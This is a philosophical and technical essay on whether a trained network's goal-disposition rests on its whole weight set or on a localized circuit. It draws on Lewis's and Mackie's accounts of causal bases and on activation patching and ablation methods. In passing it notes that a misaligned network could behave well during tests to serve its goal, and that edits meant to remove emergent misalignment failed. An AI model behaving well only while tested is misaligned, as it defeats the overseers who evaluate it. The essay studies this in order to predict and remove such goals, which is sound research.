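# Whole weight set or localized circuit: what is the causal basis of a trained network's goal-disposition?

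## Dispositions, causal bases and circuits

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Engineers often learn what a network tends to do only after training it. Some networks tend to pursue a goal, meaning that across many situations they produce outputs that lead to the same kind of result. Philosophers call a tendency like this a disposition, and many of them hold that a disposition rests on some property of the thing that has it, called its causal basis. In a trained network, the causal basis might be the whole set of weights or a small working part of the network, which researchers call a circuit. Which of these it is affects how well anyone can predict what the network will do in a new situation, and whether anyone can remove the goal.

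### A glass and its microstructure

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. The blow is the stimulus and the shattering is the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the general point that an object can have a disposition without ever manifesting it. The glass's microstructure explains why it would shatter under a blow that leaves a steel bar whole, and this microstructure is the causal basis of its fragility.

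Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, gave a definition that much of the later debate starts from. In the wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the causal basis of a disposition is the property, or complex of properties, that together with the characteristic stimulus is a "causally operative sufficient condition" for the characteristic manifestation. (Where a disposition shows itself only with some probability, the basis has to suffice for that probability.)

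According to the encyclopedia, "sufficient" here implies that, given the laws of nature, the manifestation must follow whenever an object has the basis and undergoes the stimulus. This applies to every object with the property, not just the glass on the table. If a second glass has the same microstructure but a longer stem and a different owner, and the same blow leaves it whole, then the microstructure, as described, was at most part of the basis of the first glass's fragility.

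"Operative" excludes properties that play no causal role. When a blue glass hits the floor and breaks, its blueness doesn't contribute to the breaking. Yet "blue, and with this microstructure" is just as sufficient a condition as the microstructure alone, because adding a condition to a sufficient one never makes it insufficient. Large sufficient conditions are therefore easy to find. It is harder to find a small one and show that everything in it contributes to the effect.

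In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) tightens the requirement with the notion of a "complete cause". He also adds that different fragile things may have different bases for their fragility, so a china cup and a wine glass need not break for the same reason. Likewise, two networks could pursue the same goal on different bases, so the question has to be asked about one network at a time.

Lewis also sets aside dispositions that have no causal basis, if there are any. Doing so seems safe for networks, since the disputed cases are electrons and other particles without parts. A further assumption is that the network always emits its most probable output, so the same input always produces the same output.

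### Weights, activations and circuits

A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) compares studying a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the program's instructions. Activations, the intermediate values the network computes while processing an input, change with each input and correspond roughly to the running program's variables.

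This difference affects where to look for a basis. The glass is fragile even when nothing is happening to it, and a network keeps its dispositions while it is stored on a disk. A stored network has weights and an architecture, but it computes nothing and so has no activations. The basis therefore has to lie in the weights, and the activations are part of the process that leads from stimulus to manifestation. Many circuit experiments intervene on activations, though, so their results have to be related to the weights before they count as results about a basis.

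Computation runs through a series of layers. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, each word or word fragment of the text (a token) has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block known as a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

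$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the previous layer left it and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Unroll it and the final stream is a plain sum: the numbers for the input, plus what every head and every MLP contributed along the way. That is why a researcher can take one head's contribution out of the sum and watch what happens to the output. The sum hides something, though. Each component computes its contribution from the stream that the earlier components left behind, so if those change, the same head with the same weights adds something different.

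Image networks often have channels in place of heads. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, and the resulting map of activations is one channel. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one orientation. They could see in the weights how the network builds these units. The strong positive weights that link an early curve detector to a later one are arranged in the shape of the curve.

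Olah and colleagues also gave an early definition of a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of the network, meaning a set of features (such as the curve detectors) and the weighted connections between them, often with fewer than a dozen features. This definition doesn't mention sufficiency, but later ones rely on it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph sufficient to carry a particular behavior, and counts it as faithful if the model still performs the behavior when other values replace the activations outside it. Barez and colleagues describe a line of research as the search for minimal sets of components that suffice to reproduce a behavior. Philosophers also use the word "sufficient", and it is far from obvious that they and the engineers mean the same thing by it.

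The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) switched heads off and swapped activations between inputs to find a circuit of 26 attention heads that produces most of this behaviour. How small the circuit is depends a good deal on the unit of counting. It contains 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of the total if each head is counted separately at each position in the text, as the researchers also do.

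### What makes a disposition a goal

GPT-2 small has a disposition to complete the sentence about Mary correctly. The stimulus is a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and the manifestation is outputting the name that occurs once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This is a disposition to perform a narrow task, not evidence of a goal such as getting Mary a drink. Wang and colleagues describe the task in three steps: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

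A goal-disposition is a network's tendency, across many situations, to choose outputs that bring about one kind of outcome, even though the outputs needed vary with the situation. Philosophers have had to make a similar distinction for desire. On the simplest theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics replied that a woman who stutters would then desire to stutter. The theory is usually revised to require a disposition to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring the thing about. A person who wants a mango, for example, will go to the fridge, or to the store, or ask a friend. A goal-disposition involves the same variety of means, but as defined here it does not depend on whether networks have beliefs, which is a separate dispute.

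*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved one step at a time through a grid towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares a side and from fully open to maze-like. The stimulus is a grid and a position in it. The possible outputs are up, down, left and right, and the walls affect which of them is correct. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, produced no statistically significant change in performance. If the model had merely tended to drift towards one corner, these changes would have made it perform worse.

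However, the agent did not pursue only its goal. In grids that contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The goal also came from the prompt, and a network with a goal of its own would not need to be given one. GPT-OSS-20B's weights therefore contain, at most, a disposition to head for the square that its instructions name.

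Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it has many pairs of stimulus and manifestation. A fragile vase may break from a blow, a twist or a shake, and an electron is subject to a different force at each distance from another charge. A goal-disposition has extremely many such pairs, and its causal basis has to suffice for the right output in every case where the network does act toward the goal.

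The causal basis of a goal is therefore larger than that of a sentence completion. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal" and measures it separately from the capabilities themselves. A model scores 0 if it performs no better than random choice and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, however modest those are. This is a sensible way to score behavior, since a model that fails to reach the goal may simply be bad at mazes. But a causal basis cannot leave out the abilities so easily, because the disposition manifests as the correct move, and that move depends on whatever works out the route.

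### The whole weight set or the circuit

The whole weight set seems to be a sure candidate for the causal basis. For a given architecture, the weights and the input determine the output by arithmetic, so any other network with the same architecture and weights will respond to that input in the same way. The weight set therefore passes the encyclopedia's test without exception.

The whole weight set passes too easily. It is just as sufficient for the sentence about Mary and for everything else the network does, so naming it gives the same answer whichever disposition we ask about. It also repeats the problem with the blue glass on a much larger scale, because some of the weights, perhaps most, may contribute nothing to the goal.

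A circuit avoids this fault because it consists of particular components, each with a specified role in this one behavior. But the 26 heads complete the sentence as part of GPT-2 small, alongside its other components. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place in their circuit experiments, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer in a separate experiment, the model could no longer do the task. Taken literally, "whenever" covers any network that contains exactly these 26 heads, including one with quite different MLPs, which might well not answer "Mary". If it doesn't, then either the circuit is not the causal basis, or it is a basis only against a background that somebody has chosen to hold fixed, and that choice needs a defense.

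The answer affects how researchers can predict a network's behavior. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a misaligned goal could behave well as long as doing so served that goal, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. If the basis of the goal is a small part of the network, researchers can examine that part and work out what it would do in situations that no test has covered. If the basis is the whole network, there may be no shorter way to find out than to run it. A practical obstacle, according to Barez and colleagues, is that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token, whereas pursuing a goal usually takes many.

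Removal is the harder case, because a researcher can delete a component that contributes to a goal without removing the disposition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports something close to this. Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behavior that can appear in a language model after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers identified directions in the model's activations that carried the behavior, and edited the weights so that the model would no longer write to them. They then injected activity along those directions and measured how large a dose brought the behavior back. If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should have needed a larger dose than the unedited one, but both misbehaved at 0.15. Plausibly, the edit cut off one source of the signal but left the machinery that responds to it, which would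 then also be part of the causal basis. Every edit the researchers tried on the finished weights eventually failed. The interventions that did shift the disposition acted during training, and they somewhat reduced the model's capabilities.

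## What it takes for a basis to be sufficient

The 26 heads complete the sentence about Mary only alongside the rest of GPT-2 small, and the 1982 definition leaves open whether a basis may rely on such help. Lewis's account settles this question, although he developed it while working on dispositions that the stimulus itself would destroy.

### Lewis's analysis

On the simplest account of fragility, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. The philosopher C. B. Martin found that this kind of account fails in both directions. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow on contact, even though the wire is dead until then. In reverse, the device makes a live wire dead on contact, so the wire is live but would carry no current if touched. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis remarks that the reversed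 device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker.

Lewis adds the case of a sorcerer who likes one fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but if anything ever strikes it, he will cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. The glass is still fragile, even though it would never break, because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. The argument assumes that two things have the same dispositions if they share all their intrinsic properties (the properties a thing has regardless of what surrounds it) and are subject to the same laws of nature. Likewise, a network does not lose its goal-disposition because a developer is monitoring it, ready to overwrite its weights at the first sign of the goal.

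Lewis keeps the conditional but applies it to a property of the object, which he calls B. B is a candidate for the basis of a glass's fragility if the glass would break when struck, provided it kept B for as long as breaking takes. The microstructure of the sorcerer's glass passes this test, because the glass would break if it kept that microstructure through the blow.

This test is too permissive. If a tough glass would turn fragile the moment something struck it, it would break while keeping its color, so its color would count as the basis of a fragility it doesn't yet have. Lewis therefore requires that the blow and the glass's having B together cause it to break. He also requires B to be intrinsic to the glass.

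One problem remains, which Lewis thinks Martin had pointed out to him. Suppose two properties, B and B′, together make a glass break when struck, but neither is enough alone. This glass has B but not B′, so it isn't fragile. But suppose it would gain B′ as soon as something struck it. It would then break, and B would be among the causes, because part of a cause is still a cause. The analysis so far therefore wrongly counts B as a basis and the untouched glass as fragile.

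Lewis therefore requires an "x-complete cause", which includes every contributing property intrinsic to the object x but may leave out events outside x. On his analysis, x is disposed to respond to a stimulus s with a response r exactly when x has an intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of r. In the troublesome glass, B is not a basis because the blow and B leave out B′, which would be a property of the glass itself by the time it broke.

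### The circuit in place of B

Lewis wrote about glasses and wires, so applying his argument to a network extends it. Let x be GPT-2 small, let s be a sentence with two names, and let r be the output "Mary". B is the property of having the circuit's 26 heads, with their trained weights, in their places. B′ is the property of having whatever contributes to the answer from the complement, which is everything in the network outside the circuit.

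B meets the first requirements. It is intrinsic to the network, and the network keeps it for as long as it needs to because the weights stay fixed. B is also a cause of the answer, if Wang and colleagues identified the right heads.

The 26 heads fail on completeness because they don't include the weights that turn words into numbers at the start and numbers back into words at the end. Without those weights, the heads would receive no input and the model would output no word. The heads also don't include the MLPs, which the model needs for this task. All of these are parts of GPT-2 small and not of its surroundings, so an x-complete cause must include them. The heads alone are therefore not the basis of GPT-2 small's disposition.

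Adding the missing weights to the circuit repairs this omission. The argument counts only against circuits that leave out something that contributes, so a circuit can still leave out idle parts. But the list of contributors may be long, because Lewis lets a basis include negative properties, such as the absence of a force or of food, which make a difference to what happens. If another head could overwhelm the circuit's signal but has weights that keep its output low on these sentences, then on Lewis's view that low output is plausibly part of the complete cause too.

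Unlike the glass, which lacks B′ and so isn't fragile, GPT-2 small has the circuit's complement and so does have the disposition to answer "Mary". Lewis requires only that some intrinsic property of the network be a complete cause. The heads together with the contributing parts of the complement are such a property, but the circuit by itself is not the basis.

Lewis's completeness requirement applies even when the glass has B′, though a defender of the circuit might reply that Lewis needed it only to deal with a missing B′. Lewis rejected B because a blow and B would not suffice for breaking, and that is still true after the glass gains B′. Once it has both properties the glass is fragile, and the basis of its fragility is the pair.

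Completeness sets a lower limit on the size of a basis but no upper limit. Lewis has no objection in principle to a basis as large as the object. Near the end of *Finkish Dispositions*, he explains why we can't define a fragile glass as one that would break if struck while its whole intrinsic character stayed unchanged. A glass that cannot change at all cannot bend or vibrate, so it cannot break. If struck, it would only astonish a knowledgeable observer, and Lewis is willing to say that the glass has a disposition to do that, with its entire intrinsic character as the basis.

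The failed shortcut has a parallel in networks. A network with fixed weights can still process a new sentence, but if every activation is also held at its value from an earlier input, the new sentence cannot affect the answer. This is another reason to look for the basis in the weights rather than the activations.

### Making the circuit the bearer

An x-complete cause may omit events outside x, so a defender of the circuit can attribute the disposition to the circuit instead of the network and take the circuit as x. The complement is then outside x, as are the computer and its power supply, and the heads' own weights can meet Lewis's condition.

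However, the circuit's disposition is not the same as the network's. The network responds to a sentence, while the heads receive numbers that other components have already processed. The heads then output more numbers, which lead to "Mary" only if the rest of the network processes them in the right way. A full description of the circuit's disposition therefore has to mention the rest of the network.

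McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, counts background conditions such as temperature and gravity among the circumstances in which a disposition shows itself. In an example from A. D. Smith that she discusses, astronauts take a sturdy wooden block to Neptune, knock it to the ground, and see it shatter. Smith thought the block became fragile on arrival. McKitrick replies that it was always disposed to shatter when dropped on Neptune, even while it was on Earth. By the same reasoning, the 26 heads are disposed to bring about "Mary" inside GPT-2 small wherever they are, even in another network or alone on a disk. That is true, but we can't use it to predict what another network containing the heads will do.

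An example from Lewis shows how the circuit's disposition can differ from the network's. Lewis and a certain disc are disposed so that he would have a sensation of yellow if they came together. We can attribute this disposition to the disc, to Lewis or to the pair, and it ordinarily doesn't matter which. But suppose that meeting the disc would change Lewis, though not the disc, so that the pair would produce no sensation of yellow. The disc would still be disposed to produce that sensation in an unchanged Lewis, but it would never do so, because meeting it would change him.

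Further training can separate a circuit from its network in a plainer way. If it changes the MLPs but not the 26 heads, the heads are still disposed to bring about "Mary" in GPT-2 small as it was before that training, though the retrained network may no longer answer "Mary". The two dispositions are therefore distinct, and a basis for the circuit's is not automatically a basis for the network's.

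Changing the bearer of the disposition also favors the circuit less than it seems to. In Lewis's example, the disc has no better claim to the disposition than the observer does. Similarly, the complement is disposed to bring about "Mary" when joined to the 26 heads, and a single contributing MLP is disposed to do so when joined to everything else. Every contributing part has the disposition in this sense, so having it cannot single out the circuit as where the goal or task resides.

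In some cases it may be wrong to attribute the disposition to the circuit at all. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother, because its basis is intrinsic to the brother. Yet he also counts HIV as a lethal virus, although it kills by weakening the body's defenses against other infections. Lewis doesn't compare these cases, but a plausible difference is that the virus does something that leads to the death, while Willie does nothing to bring about the harm his brother would inflict.

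The heads that handle the sentence about Mary resemble the virus, because they carry information about which name to output. A circuit for a goal could be more like Willie. For example, a few components might record where a target is, while the rest of the network works out how to get there. Saying that those few components are disposed to reach the target would credit them with work that the rest of the network mostly does.

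### Allowing extrinsic dispositions

Lewis knew that requiring intrinsic bases could have surprising consequences. For example, if negative charge turned out to depend on the state of a surrounding aether, electrons would not themselves be disposed to repel one another. He accepted that risk rather than say that Willie's own disposition makes him dangerous.

McKitrick rejects the requirement and argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can gain or lose them without changing in itself. One of her examples is a city that is safe from air attack because another country runs a defense system outside its borders. If that country withdraws its protection, the city becomes vulnerable, though nothing inside it has changed. Vulnerability has the usual marks of a disposition, which are a manifestation (harm), circumstances in which it occurs (an attack), and an associated conditional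 (if someone attacked the city, it would suffer harm). She also borrows an example from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, whose key would lose the power to open his front door if someone changed the lock. The key would keep a different, intrinsic disposition, the power to open locks of the old design.

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, still defends the traditional view, partly for its simplicity and partly because a thing seems to have its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with McKitrick and finds a tension in Lewis's position. His treatment of a fragile glass in protective packing allows one to say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, although an unpacked duplicate clearly is.

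Even if McKitrick is right that dispositions can be extrinsic, the circuit is still not a sufficient basis if the network is the bearer. The basis of an extrinsic disposition can include things outside the bearer, but the weights outside the circuit are still inside the network. The circuit is insufficient because it omits those weights, and allowing a basis to include things outside the network doesn't change that.

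If the circuit is the bearer, McKitrick's view does make a difference. The closest parallel is her example of weight, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. On this account, a person's weight is a disposition to produce a certain reading on a scale in whatever gravitational field the person is in, so an astronaut's weight changes on the Moon. Similarly, the 26 heads could have a disposition to bring about "Mary" in whatever network currently contains them, and they could lose it if they were moved to another network. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a circuit performs a task.

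But the circuit alone cannot be the basis of that disposition. The heads would have the same intrinsic properties in a network with different MLPs, so if they would not bring about "Mary" there, those properties don't suffice for the answer. The basis has to include the fact that the heads sit in a suitable complement, just as the basis of the city's safety has to include the defense system. A defender could count the complement as part of the stimulus instead, but the result would be the intrinsic disposition that the heads have in every network, like that of the block that would shatter on Neptune. McKitrick doesn't discuss circuits. This conclusion combines her examples with the requirement that a basis suffice in every object that has it.

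### Treating the complement as background

A more natural defense of the circuit is that people usually explain an event by mentioning one or two causes and taking the rest for granted, so perhaps researchers can take the weights outside the circuit for granted too.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gave an exact account of what people do when they single out a cause in this way. His example is a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. They know that it was not sufficient either, since there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a working sprinkler in the right place. What they mean, according to Mackie, is that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together sufficed, although other sets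 would also have sufficed. He calls this an inus condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, A is an inus condition of P when

$$P \leftrightarrow (A \land X) \lor Y,$$

and neither A nor X suffices by itself. Here P is the fire, A is the short-circuit, X is the other conditions that had to accompany it, and Y covers every other way in which the fire could have started.

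For the network, let P be the answer "Mary", A be the 26 heads, X be the contributing parts of the complement, and Y be any other mechanism that would give the same answer. The heads are then an inus condition, and so count as a cause in the ordinary sense. But an inus condition is by definition insufficient, so on this account the heads are only part of the basis.

Mackie has a second idea that helps the circuit more. He holds that every causal question assumes a "causal field", a range of cases within which the effect sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't. "What causes influenza?" may be a question about human beings in general. It may also be a question about people already exposed to the virus, some of whom fall ill while others don't. A cause has to distinguish the cases with the effect from the cases without it, and a feature that is present throughout the field cannot do that. So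 if X is present throughout the field, it drops out of the formula:

$$P \leftrightarrow A \lor Y.$$

A is sufficient within that field. So among networks with the same complement as GPT-2 small, having the 26 heads is enough to produce the answer "Mary", provided that the researchers have found the right heads.

This is a serious defense, because every claim of sufficiency assumes some background conditions. A condition strictly sufficient for the fire would have to include that no nuclear explosion destroyed the Earth a moment later, and Mackie uses the causal field to exclude such possibilities. The whole weight set also needs a causal field, since it produces nothing without a computer that does the arithmetic correctly.

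However, A and X play the same role in the original formula. If the heads are present throughout the field and the complement varies, then A drops out, and the complement becomes sufficient:

$$P \leftrightarrow X \lor Y.$$

In Mackie's example of such a switch, exposure to radiation may be the cause of a man's skin cancer if the question is why he developed it now and not earlier, but it cannot be the cause if the question is why he developed it when other exposed men did not. Mackie says it is generally "an arbitrary matter" whether we treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the field. He also considers it arbitrary to call one condition the main cause and another secondary when both are equally indispensable.

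John Stuart Mill had made a similar objection more than a century earlier. He held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of its conditions, and that people choose one of them to call "the cause" according to their purposes at the time. If a man dies after eating a certain dish, people say the dish killed him, but his constitution and his state of health that day may have been just as necessary. Lewis's complete cause descends from Mill's "whole cause". If Mill was right, researchers who call the heads the basis and the MLPs the background are describing what they chose to vary, not a difference in kind between heads and MLPs.

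Lewis's own rule is less arbitrary in this respect. Once we specify which object has the disposition, that object's boundary determines what a complete cause may leave out. If the network has the disposition, a complete cause may leave out the power supply but not the MLPs.

Permanence does not provide a natural division inside the network. Mackie suggests that the field consists of some of a thing's more permanent features. A short-circuit is an event, whereas the inflammable material was there all along. Once training is over, the heads and the MLPs are equally permanent, and the only passing event is the arrival of the input. A division by permanence therefore puts the input on one side and the whole weight set on the other.

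A comparison over time gives a better reason to single out some of the weights. Suppose further training changed only a few of a network's weights, and the network had a goal afterwards but not before. If the question is what made the difference, the answer is the changed weights, and the unchanged ones belong to the causal field. This explains how the network acquired the disposition, but it doesn't show that the changed weights would produce the behavior by themselves.

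Mackie's account also clarifies what experiments can establish about a cause. In the method of difference, a researcher compares a case in which the effect occurs with one in which it doesn't, keeping all other relevant conditions the same. For instance, someone dips blue litmus paper into a liquid, and the paper turns red. If some condition is necessary and sufficient for the change, the dipping is at least an inus condition of it. Repeated comparisons can identify the cause more precisely, as when researchers move from "wine causes intoxication" to "alcohol causes intoxication". But Mackie points out that the method doesn't show that the features common to both cases are irrelevant. The dye was in the paper before and after the dipping, and without it the paper wouldn't have turned red. An experiment that varies a circuit and keeps the complement the same can therefore show that the circuit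 contributes, but not how much the complement contributes.

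## What ablation and activation patching show

Researchers find circuits by interfering with a network while it processes a prompt and measuring how the output changes. Some experiments show that a component is necessary for a behavior and others that it is sufficient, but only under the conditions the researcher held fixed.

### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching starts from two similar prompts that call for different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The researcher then runs the model three times:

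1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the clean run.

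If the patched run produces "Paris" and the corrupted run didn't, the patched activation carries something that matters to the answer. Often the change is only partial, so researchers need a scale. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. If $LD$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

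This is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean behavior. For example, if $LD$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch restored 75% of the difference.

All three runs use the same weights. In the patched run, the researcher changes a single activation. Everything upstream of it keeps its value from the Colosseum prompt, and the model recomputes everything downstream with the patch in place.

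Whatever the two prompts have in common also stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not a component that makes the model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. In Mackie's terms, it belongs to the causal field, like the dye in the litmus paper.

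### Noising and denoising

In denoising, the researcher copies clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore the behavior. In noising, the researcher copies corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe activations that pass the denoising test as sufficient to restore the behavior, and those that pass the noising test as necessary to maintain it. The patched component operates among corrupted activations in denoising and among clean ones in noising.

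They show how much this matters with a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C feeds the output. Each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C may be an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, or an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

| Run | A | B | C as an AND gate | C as an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
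| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 (behavior breaks) | 1 (no effect) |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 (no effect) | 1 (behavior returns) |

The results for B are the same by symmetry, and patching C itself always changes the output. Noising therefore finds all three components of the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. (Heimersheim and Nanda mistakenly write that under noising in the OR circuit, "only denoising C restores the output", where they should say that only noising C breaks it.) *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that the opposite is true of denoising.

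Each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, while each input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. Testing in only one direction therefore misses parts of one kind of gate. Chen and colleagues point out that most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising. If such a method removes components one at a time, it discards the first input to an OR gate because the gate still works without it, then keeps the other because the gate now depends on it. The order of the search therefore determines which input ends up in the circuit.

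Real components are rarely fully on or off, and Chen and colleagues add a third type of gate, the adder, in which each input contributes its own share. Either noising or denoising can find these inputs. They looked for all three types in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like the one about Mary. The OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different jobs.

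### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Even when denoising a component fully restores a behavior, the component may depend on others that the experiment doesn't reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" in response to the two words together.

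When the corrupted prompt is random English words, noising the head, the neuron or the encoding of either word breaks the behavior, so all of them are necessary. In denoising, restoring only the head's activation has no effect, because the neuron still lacks a clean signal for "Peace". Restoring only the encoding of "Peace" also fails, because the signal for "Nobel" is missing. But restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize".

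The neuron's saved activation comes from the clean run, where the neuron received clean inputs from the head and from the word "Peace". The patch therefore carries over the result of those earlier steps along with the neuron's own contribution, so it does not show that the neuron could produce "Prize" without the head. With the head disabled, the same neuron with the same weights would not produce "Prize" when the model was given the prompt "Nobel Peace".

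Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit. Restoring activations partway through the network can bring back a behavior even if the earlier steps that normally produce those activations aren't working. In the extreme case, copying the entire final residual stream from the clean run would restore any behavior, since the output depends on nothing else. "Sufficient to restore" thus means that the remaining steps can produce the answer from an intermediate result. A causal basis has to be sufficient for the whole process, starting from the prompt.

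### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation is meant to remove a component's contribution, but the later layers still need a value in its place. Researchers mainly use three kinds of replacement. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value from another prompt, which is the same as noising. All three keep the weights and the prompt the same and test whether the component is necessary, but they differ in the information that the component must supply.

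Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about positions, which is the same for every text of a given length. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it, so the connection appears necessary. Both results are valid, because the choice of ablation determines whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

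The same choice arises for the sentence about Mary. According to Miller and colleagues, a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model answer with a name should use zero ablation. Mean ablation finds the circuit that picks the right name when the model is already going to output a name.

Zero is not a neutral value, however, because later components may rely on a typical level of input, and a zero can put them in a state that never occurs in normal use. Damage to the output then shows that the network can't handle an unusual value, but not necessarily that it was using the information. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem when they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that encode a word. One head in GPT-2 small, which normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice, appeared to harm performance. They suspect the noise had disrupted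 the head's normal operation.

### Ablating everything outside the circuit

Experiments on single components suggest which ones belong to a circuit. To confirm the circuit as a whole, researchers keep its components running and ablate the entire complement at once. Miller and colleagues write the output of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$F(x) = M\big(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})\big), \quad a \notin C,$$

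where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ stands for any activation outside the circuit, and $\tilde{a}$ is the value that replaces it. The "do" means that the researcher sets the value by hand. If $F(x)$ is close to the full model's output across the test prompts, the circuit is faithful.

This test supports a stronger kind of sufficiency than denoising does, because the circuit has to compute every intermediate result itself, starting from the prompt. The neuron in the Nobel example would fail on its own, because with the head ablated it would never receive the signal for "Nobel". The test is also stricter than denoising the whole circuit during a corrupted run, where clean information could reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

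*Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies this sufficiency test to a model trained on protein sequences. The researchers zeroed every component outside a chosen subset, which was first a group of attention heads, then those heads plus MLPs, and finally the full proposed circuit. Researchers often add a necessity test, in which they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran both tests on small models trained to predict Python code. The models still performed the tasks when the researchers froze every component outside the circuit at its average, but did much worse when they removed only the circuit's few components.

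The result of an ablation or patching test depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Some researchers define a circuit by its connections, but when they test it, they keep every outgoing connection from each component that sends a signal within the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections, so much of that accuracy can come from connections outside the circuit as defined.

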